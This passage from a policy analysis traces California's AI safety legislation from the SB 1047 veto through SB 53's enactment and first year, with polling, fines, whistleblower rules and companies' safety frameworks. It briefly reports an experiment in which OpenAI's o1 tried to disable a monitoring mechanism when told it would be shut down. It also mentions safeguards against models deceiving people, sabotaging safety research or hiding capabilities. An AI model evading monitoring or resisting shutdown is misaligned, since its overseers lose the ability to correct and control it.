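| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | 62% | 25% |

The Bold Decision result is so different because of the question's wording, which *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) prints in full. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency to determine how companies could develop AI models, that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that the bill might drive companies out of the state. The question gave no argument for the bill.

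The bill still included a new agency when the poll took place, but it never imposed requirements on small start-ups unless they trained enormously expensive models. The American Prospect reported that Wiener called the poll a manipulative push poll describing "a made-up bill no one is authoring". *California’s AI Safety Bill faces political obstacles* (2024), a forecast of 18 September, described companies leaving as unlikely even if the bill became law.

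The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) campaigns for AI regulation, so its polls also drew suspicion. The July question in AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) gave arguments from both sides. The August question, reported in *Poll*, asked about the bill as it stood while Anthropic was seeking changes. Ball helped write the questions for the September survey, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. The new wording mentioned audits, a state board and lawsuits by the Attorney General, and the pollsters randomised the order of the arguments, as Mowshowitz notes. Net support was 37 points, compared with 39 in July, so AIPI's earlier wording had probably not inflated the result much.

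The September question still contrasted a vivid danger, biological weapons, with fairly abstract worries about open-source AI and concentrated power. Net support was 55 points lower in the Bold Decision poll, taken only five weeks earlier. Most voters had probably not thought about the bill before someone described it to them.

The two polls' findings on who should regulate are more compatible than they seem. In Rosenblatt's survey, voters preferred federal to state policy by 51% to 25%. In AIPI's, 47% wanted California to lead if Congress did nothing, while 34% wanted to leave the matter to Washington regardless. A voter could prefer federal policy and still want California to lead if Congress did nothing, and Newsom's own position was close to this.

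### The governor's reasons, tested

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and that companies must adopt safety protocols. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, but he objected to SB 1047's method.

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill regulated models by size. Smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote. Because he said only what may happen, the claim can't be judged right or wrong, but there is now some evidence on both sides. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study Newsom commissioned after the veto, cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a sign that developers needed less computing power to reach a given level of ability. It also listed Alibaba's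 QwQ-32B among the frontier models of March 2025. That model has 32 billion parameters, so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it would have needed over 500 trillion tokens of training text to reach SB 1047's threshold, far more than any developer is known to have used.

However, the clearest warnings that Bommasani and colleagues collected were about large companies' flagship models. OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Large companies also publish the most about their tests, so the lack of similar warnings about small models is only weak evidence that they are safe.

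Newsom later dropped this objection. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold as SB 1047, plus a revenue test for its heavier duties. His experts had advised against using compute alone and thought it worked best as a first filter, if at all. They also cautioned against generic measures of company size, since small companies can build influential models. But they accepted that a revenue test could make sense for protecting start-ups.

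Newsom also feared that SB 1047 would give the public a false sense of security. Nobody can test this because the bill never took effect, but the worry applies at least as much to SB 53, which targets similar models with lighter duties. Mowshowitz and the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes, did not believe that Newsom would have signed a broader bill. His signing of SB 53 in 2025 supports their view, because choosing a lighter bill fits his earlier concern about a chilling effect much better than his complaint that SB 1047 covered too few models.

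The third objection in the veto message was that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". But the bill regulated how companies trained, secured and released a model, with no separate rules for tasks such as summarising an email or answering a customer. The developer of a general-purpose model also can't know every setting in which people will use it. SB 53 doesn't take the setting into account either.

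Newsom wanted a framework that could keep up with the technology. When he signed SB 53, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) promoted the law's yearly recommendations for updates as a sign of responsiveness. SB 1047 was more adaptable in one respect, because a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds itself from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. Critics of SB 1047 had a better point when they objected that the bill didn't allow compute to be replaced with another measure, as Phillips-Robins and Singer explain. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General do that, but the enacted law does not.

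Finally, Newsom wanted regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". He also complained that the governor's office had not raised these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. Of the promises in his veto message, Newsom most clearly kept the one to work with experts.

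### Forecasts after the veto

Wiener said the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". This was slightly too broad, since Newsom had just signed AB 2013, which required developers to publish information about their training data starting in 2026. For catastrophic risk, it was nearly true until SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, called the veto a dangerous gamble with public safety. No AI disaster on the scale the bill was meant to prevent is known to have happened in 2025, but that doesn't show the risk was worth taking.

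Opponents hoped for federal rules instead. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Lofgren repeated after the veto that the issue belonged at the federal level, which would make compliance easier for companies. She was expressing more a preference than a forecast, and Congress had not acted on it by December 2026.

Most people who commented expected another attempt in California. Bloomberg's *Author of Vetoed California AI Bill Says Issue Not Going Away* (2024) reported that Wiener would not say whether he would reintroduce the bill, but that he called the governor's working group "a big step forward". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company would look for a consensus the following year. A small Manifold market, *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, was at only 52% at one point, and Manifold resolved it as yes on 4 October 2025.

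Predictions about the form the next bill would take were less accurate. Newsom had asked for attention to how people use AI, so several commentators expected a sprawling law covering every business that used AI. Samuel Hammond, an economist, wrote that the next attempt would "no doubt" be a "SAG-AFTRA bill from hell", meaning one shaped by the actors' union. Another commentator, Teortaxes, expected SB 1047 to come back stronger than those asking for a veto had wanted. Mowshowitz thought SB 1047 was probably the lightest well-designed bill the industry would ever get. None of these predictions came true, because SB 53 still targeted frontier developers and required less of them than SB 1047 had. Mowshowitz did list ways Newsom might come to support a bill aimed at frontier models, including his advisers changing their minds.

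Ball shared the fear of use-based rules but thought people could avoid them by being "smarter, friendlier, and less cynical", and he came closest to predicting what happened. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional the day after the veto, argued that SB 1047 was a sweeping bill and that the public had seriously debated only its liability rules. SB 53 left those rules out. *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, from the conservative think tank AEI, argued that the veto could lead to safer policy and called for more transparency and better ways of building consensus. California got some of both, but no one can test whether it is safer than it would have been under SB 1047.

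### The California Report

Newsom asked three people to lead the expert study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had argued against SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, received over 60 submissions about it and released the final version on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill.

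Bommasani and colleagues' account of what counts as evidence matters most to the argument over the veto. Newsom had contrasted SB 1047 with rules against demonstrable risks. The experts answered that evidence includes modelling, simulations, tests designed to provoke bad behaviour and comparisons with other industries. They noted that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They acknowledged that acting early might prove unnecessary, but thought that waiting for proof might leave society unprepared. This is close to Wiener's case for acting before a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that SB 1047's particular duties were the right ones.

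They also found that evidence of danger had grown between the draft and the final version. In one cited experiment, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5% of runs after researchers told it that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal. The experts considered such results a reason for outside scrutiny, though not evidence of an immediate risk.

Their approach was "trust but verify". Developers know most about their models, so the state should use that knowledge, but outsiders need a way to check what companies claim. An index of major developers had given them average scores of only 31% for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. The experts proposed several remedies:

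- Developers would publish information about their training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects on society.
- Outside researchers would have legal protection when they tested models in good faith.
- Whistleblower protection could cover a company's breach of its own safety policy, even where no law had been broken.
- Developers would have to report serious incidents, starting from a narrow list, while users could report them voluntarily.

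The last proposal drew on aviation and medicine, where regulators use such reports to spot problems that nobody thought to list in advance. The experts warned that even mandatory reporting systems often miss events, as happened with vaccine reactions, and that the state would need staff to read the reports.

### From the report to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the experts had published anything. On 9 July, three weeks after their final report, he amended it to require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and to report critical incidents within 15 days. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented these duties as building on the experts' recommendations. The bill kept its existing whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster.

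The rewrite reflected the "trust" in the slogan more than the "verify". It required companies to disclose any outside testing but did not require them to arrange any. Legislators added an audit clause later that month, but it was eventually removed. Newsom later signed a separate law, SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

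### A lost year, or a law that could pass?

The veto delayed binding rules by about a year. Most of SB 1047's duties would have started in January 2025, and SB 53's started in January 2026. It also left California without SB 1047's stronger duties, such as the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the yearly audits. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) describes a law that helps the state monitor, evaluate and respond to incidents, whereas SB 1047 was meant to stop dangerous releases beforehand. It is harder to say how much safety California lost, because nobody knows how courts would have read "reasonable care" or whether SB 1047 would have survived a legal challenge.

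The case for the veto is that it led to a law with much wider support. The Hill's *Newsom signs new AI rules* reported that SB 53 was better received than SB 1047 and that Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about the earlier bill, endorsed it. Clark praised SB 53 for avoiding "prescriptive technical mandates". Wiener had allowed for such an outcome in 2024, saying that if SB 1047's failure led to real policy, "that's a win in the long run" (*Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, 2024). The working group probably helped too, because SB 53 drew on a report co-led by Li, which made it harder to dismiss as the work of AI-safety campaigners.

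SB 1047 had passed both chambers comfortably and needed only Governor Newsom's signature. Wiener had accepted large amendments in August 2024 and said he would have welcomed the governor's suggestions. So California could probably have enacted a transparency law that Newsom would sign that year, without a veto first, but he might never have accepted the bill's stronger duties.

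## SB 53: what California enacted in 2025 and what was predicted of it

Some safety campaigners thought SB 53 was too weak to change what AI companies do, while trade groups expected even this lighter law to hold back innovation. Legislators rewrote much of the bill a week before passing it, so both sides sometimes argued about wording that was no longer in it. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), settles several of these disputes.

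### What companies must publish

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year. It can change the framework at any time, but it must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

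The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten subjects. Two days before the final vote, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025), described a company's duty as explaining "whether and how" it assesses and manages catastrophic risks.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the document that many companies already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

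Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith isn't a violation.

### What they must report to the state

Some of the most serious risks could arise before a company releases a model, for example if the model evades the company's controls during internal use. Large developers must therefore send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

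All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the listed incidents involve actual death or injury. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES need only give the date, a plain description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can report incidents too, although Cal OES doesn't have to review what they send.

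All of these reports are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, Cal OES must give the governor and legislature a yearly summary that doesn't name any company.

Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and if it breaks them, it also violates SB 53. This could make voluntary federal guidance binding on a company that chose to follow it. The option covers only incident reporting, so the company would still have to publish a framework and transparency reports.

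### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern.

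The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so a start-up that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and skipped its transparency report would be breaking the law but would face no fine under SB 53.

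It is also unclear how many companies the law covers. The San Francisco Public Press counted five when Newsom signed the bill: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. In late January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. The counts probably differ because companies disclose little about their training compute, which SB 53's transparency reports don't have to include.

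### How the bill shrank

The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener added the duties for developers in July. Legislators weakened the bill in late August and rewrote it on 5 September. The Assembly passed it a week later, and the Senate accepted the changes on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 drafts, summer 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
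|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue line for large developers | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changes to who is covered | State agency can adjust compute thresholds | Attorney General can redefine covered developers | Legislature only, with yearly official advice |
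| Who can safely report a danger | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees and contractors | Covered employees |
| When theft of weights is reportable | If it raises the risk of critical harm | If it could lead to safety risks | If it causes death or injury |

In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill did not yet specify the amount of the fine. Legislators later set the maximum at $10 million and then cut it. The September rewrite also dropped large developers' less powerful models from the bill and moved risk assessments of internal models from public documents to confidential summaries. The final law was stricter in one respect, lowering the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to more than 50.

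SB 53 omits several of SB 1047's main duties, including the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement, the duty of reasonable care and the identity checks on cloud customers. It also omits the provision allowing the Attorney General to seek damages.

The committee's analysis described the amendments as a response to opponents' concerns. Wiener's spokesman told the Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the talks, but Wiener's office wouldn't identify who had asked for which edit.

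David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, warned a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that lobbyists would press legislators to weaken AI bills, sometimes through several rounds and at the last minute, according to the San Francisco Public Press. That happened with SB 53. Harris also said such edits could leave a bill "meaningless", which is much more debatable.

### The argument that the law is toothless

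The broadest criticism is that companies write their own standards. *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* contrasted SB 1047's mandatory safety testing with what it called voluntary disclosure in SB 53. Disclosure under SB 53 is actually compulsory, but the law requires only the testing that a company's framework promises.

Supporters replied that the law makes those promises enforceable. Before SB 53, a company could ignore its own safety policy without violating any California law on frontier AI. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic argued that without such a law, laboratories "could face growing incentives to dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. That forecast cannot be tested because the bill passed.

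The reply works best for specific promises, such as running a named test before each release. If a company promises only "appropriate safeguards", it would be hard to show that it broke the promise, and the threat of a fine gives its lawyers a reason to prefer vague language. A company could also weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version. It would have to explain the change publicly, which might embarrass it, but the state couldn't reject the explanation as unconvincing.

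The fines are small for companies of this size. A large developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is always less than

$1 million ÷ $500 million = 0.2% of its revenue.

The share falls as the company grows:

| Annual revenue | Maximum fine as a share of revenue | Time needed to earn $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours |
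| $5 billion | 0.02% | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |

Under SB 53, 500 maximum fines would add up to 1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might treat a missing document as one violation or as many. SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been above $10 million for a newly trained model, but only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 allows fines for a missing report even if nobody was hurt.

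The Public Press divided the $1 million maximum fine by 50 casualties and got $20,000 per life. This misdescribes the penalty, because SB 53 fines a company for failing to publish, report, tell the truth or follow its framework, not for causing a catastrophe. If a company met all of those requirements and its model still killed 50 people, SB 53 would impose no fine, though victims could still sue under existing law. Critics could reasonably object more to the lack of a fine in that case than to the $20,000 figure.

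Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, thought even a low fine is useful as a signal, because companies would have no reason to comply without one. A lawsuit by the Attorney General could also damage a company's reputation or worry its customers. That seems likely to matter more to a large company than the fine, but it depends on the state being willing to sue.

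The state also needs staff who can spot violations. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the Justice Department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and could not do the work without new funding. Some of that estimate seems to date from earlier drafts of the bill, in which incident reports went to the Attorney General. The analysis gave no cost for Cal OES, which now receives the reports.

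#### How many employees can speak up

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published in Tech Policy Press, objected that SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors, consultants, external auditors and employees whose work doesn't directly address critical incidents. Excluding outsiders matters because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways do protect contractors.

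The text of SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before any harm has occurred, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger. The Public Press therefore went too far in reporting that the law protects most disclosures only after someone has been hurt. The list of critical safety incidents helps define who counts as a covered employee, but it doesn't limit what that employee can report. Wiener told the outlet in November 2025 that he thought the protection applied before or after harm.

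The Institute for Law & AI also notes that existing California labour law protects any employee who reports a violation of law. Since SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its framework or mislead the public about it, an engineer outside the safety team is protected when reporting either violation. This partly answers the complaint about narrow coverage, but it doesn't help contractors or ordinary employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

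The institute's other criticisms are better founded. An employee who expects a model to kill 49 people may not qualify for the special protection, and few people could estimate so precisely the toll of a new kind of accident. The Labor Commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although an employee who sues can also win damages. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower coverage as a compromise. He said companies feared that a larger group might use the protections unfairly or expose trade secrets.

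#### Audits and evidence

Without an audit, the state has to rely heavily on companies' own accounts. SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General access to unredacted documents, whereas SB 53 requires companies to keep them but gives the state no general right to inspect them. The audit requirement in the summer draft wouldn't have started until 2030, so removing it has no effect before then, and legislators could restore it by that date.

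Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another of the bill's sponsors, defended the law as "evidence-generating policy". He argued that nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause, so the state should first collect information to guide later rules. That is a sensible reason to start with disclosure, and the expert group had made a similar argument.

SB 53 is not especially well designed for collecting evidence. Companies must report only a narrow set of incidents, so Cal OES might receive very few reports. It would also lose an early warning if it didn't learn that a model's weights had been stolen until somebody was hurt. Outside researchers will see only the published frameworks, the transparency reports and whatever the yearly summaries reveal. The evidence will probably reveal more about what companies claim to do than about whether their safeguards work.

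### The argument that it asks too much

Most of the organised opposition came from trade groups. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. In a joint letter quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, they called a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" excessive. Under the law, $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on the severity of the violation, so a minor error should bring a smaller fine. But the groups were right that the law gives companies no time to correct a mistake before facing a fine. They had asked for at least 60 days.

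They also complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. The final law largely addresses this by requiring only basic information in the first report and letting the company amend it later.

They also objected to the revenue threshold. Citing the governor's experts, they argued that small developers can build dangerous models too and that the law should focus on the model's risk. This objection was more surprising, because extending the heavier duties to small companies would have increased the burden on the start-ups that industry groups usually say they want to protect.

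The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, said that uncertainty about what counts as catastrophic risk "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad". The word "could" makes this claim impossible to score as a forecast. In its letter, the group also criticized a $100 million compute-cost threshold that the September bill didn't contain, and warned about paperwork for start-ups, although the framework duty applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The supporters' letter in the same Senate document was also out of date, because it described a power for the Attorney General to redefine covered developers that legislators had already removed.

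After Newsom signed the bill, CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) warned of chilled innovation and "a medley of compliance burdens". The second warning had a concrete basis, since New York's RAISE bill, as passed that June, gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Two months after the paper's warning, New York's proposed amendment copied large parts of SB 53 almost word for word, the San Francisco Public Press reported.

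Day (2025), who leads the start-up lobby group American Innovators Network, warned in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* that regulating models state by state risked "50 different compliance regimes". She thought the cost would fall hardest on small laboratories and might drive them overseas. SB 53 itself imposes duties on almost no start-ups, so her argument depends on other states passing broader or conflicting laws. She also thought that early state action often delays national rules. Congress has passed none since SB 53, but this is weak support for her view because it had passed none before either.

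*California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that a16z's chief legal officer and its head of AI policy claimed that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, risked exceeding the limits on how states can regulate interstate commerce. The firm had also made this constitutional argument against SB 1047. The claim was about state bills in general, and only a court can decide whether it applies to SB 53.

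Other commentators expected the law to reduce variation between states. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that it effectively sets a national standard, since a large company is unlikely to keep different safety practices in each state. This argument seems plausible for a framework, which covers how a company develops a model for every market. It is weaker for deadlines and reporting forms, where a company could follow each state's rules.

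Brookings also reported a worry that developers might stay just below 10^26 operations or $500 million in revenue to avoid the law. Few companies would give up a better model or more sales to save the cost of publishing a framework.

### Where the companies stood in September 2025

Anthropic was the only major developer to support the bill publicly. The company preferred federal rules but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Like SB 1047, the bill would require more of some competitors than of Anthropic, which gave the company a commercial reason to support it.

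In a letter to Newsom that didn't name SB 53, OpenAI asked California to treat companies as compliant with state safety rules if they met federal or European standards. The enacted law accepts federal standards only for incident reporting and doesn't accept European standards.

Google took no public position. Meta launched a political fundraising group to resist AI regulation, according to the Public Press. CPO Magazine's *California's Pioneering AI Safety Law Forces Greater Transparency, Establishes Whistleblower Protections* nevertheless described both Meta and OpenAI as former opponents who had seemingly made peace with SB 53. By December OpenAI was lobbying New York's governor to bring the RAISE Act into line with California's law, which gives that description some support in OpenAI's case. Meta's spending suggests that it still opposed state regulation more broadly, even if it had accepted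 SB 53.

SB 53 drew less formal opposition than SB 1047 had in 2024. The Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047, while the Assembly committee listed nine groups against SB 53, four of which would have accepted it with further changes. Some companies may have left the objections to their trade groups, so the drop probably overstates how much the industry's opposition had weakened.

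## SB 53's first year in force

SB 53's main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, so by early December the predictions could be compared with eleven months of practice. Several groups have examined the companies' public frameworks, but much less is known about what companies and their employees have told the state.

### The frameworks companies published

Anthropic described its SB 53 compliance framework on 19 December 2025 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. It was the first major company to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of the AI system. Anthropic also kept its older, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

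OpenAI also ended up with two documents. In May 2026 it added to its Preparedness Framework a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks by July. The San Francisco Public Press had counted the same five companies as covered when Newsom signed the bill.

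SB 53 is not the only reason companies have published frameworks. Twelve had done so before it took effect, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have one. The clearest sign of the state laws' influence is that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents to comply with them.

Because the company has two documents, it is unclear which one it must follow. If a court decided that only the newer document counted as the "frontier AI framework" under SB 53, the company could depart from its older policy without violating its framework, but it still couldn't mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

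### How specific they are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks just before SB 53 took effect, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

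The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since those other industries have had decades to develop their methods. The companies' wording matters more for SB 53. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most described major decisions like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which are hard to enforce.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the companies also differed in how often they promised to test their models and in whether their safeguards extended to deleting a dangerous model's weights or only to pausing development.

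In *Silent Revision* (2026), Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

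Six of the revisions date from 2026:

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added | Share of changes the company did not clearly identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
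| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

The last column includes changes that a company mentioned only as part of a general theme. Across all eight revisions that came with an account of the changes, companies failed to clearly identify 64% of material changes and did not mention 30% at all, even as part of a theme. They failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

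Zhu found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, but this figure excludes new commitments. In the six revisions from 2026, companies weakened, removed or relocated 117 commitments, strengthened 45 and added 121. Meta made nearly half of the additions. The count gives every commitment equal weight, so it can't show whether the frameworks became safer overall.

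The critics of SB 53 have their best example in Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which weakened, removed or relocated 56 of the policy's 69 commitments. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening the commitments that bound it regardless of what competitors did, but it didn't mention dropping a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company had endorsed SB 53 partly to stop laboratories from weakening their safety programmes, but the law didn't prevent it from loosening its policy a few months later.

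Transparency about revisions didn't improve after the law took effect either. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three earlier revisions that came with an account of the changes, and 67% in the five from 2026. The later group includes Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover, and Microsoft, which the Public Press did not list as covered. Without them, the later figure is 64% (125 of 194 changes), still above the earlier 60%. Three revisions in each group are too few to show what effect the law had.

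Zhu also studied mainly the companies' older policies. SB 53's duty to explain material changes within 30 days applies to the framework the law requires, which for Anthropic is arguably its separate compliance document. Anthropic's changelog lists four versions of that document between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company withdrew the first three, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. If xAI is a large frontier developer and the document it revised in June is the framework SB 53 requires, its silence about the revision looks harder to reconcile with the duty.

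The study has some weaknesses. Claude models, which Anthropic makes, did the first round of coding and most of the reliability checks, and Zhu settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, which affects the 64% figure more than the 30% one.

The Future of Life Institute similarly said the 2026 frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) attributes the problem to the law itself, arguing that SB 53 gets companies to state what they intend to do rather than prove what they do. So far, the critics who expected vague frameworks seem to have been right, although vague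 frameworks were already common before the law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, according to the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*.

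OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their capabilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

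OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report released with the model. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, though it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

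The Midas Project rejected both parts of this defence. It pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, also read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

SB 53 would let the state fine OpenAI for breaking its own framework, but the state would have to show that the framework required the safeguards and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. The law's exception for reasonable, good-faith statements covers what a company says, so it wouldn't clearly excuse OpenAI for sincerely misreading its own framework. But ambiguous wording in the framework would help OpenAI, because a court would first have to decide what the company had promised. Stelling and colleagues had warned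 in December that it was legally unclear what counted as a violation.

OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute easily by amending its framework before the release to limit the safeguards to highly autonomous models. The Midas Project would then have had a much weaker legal case. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

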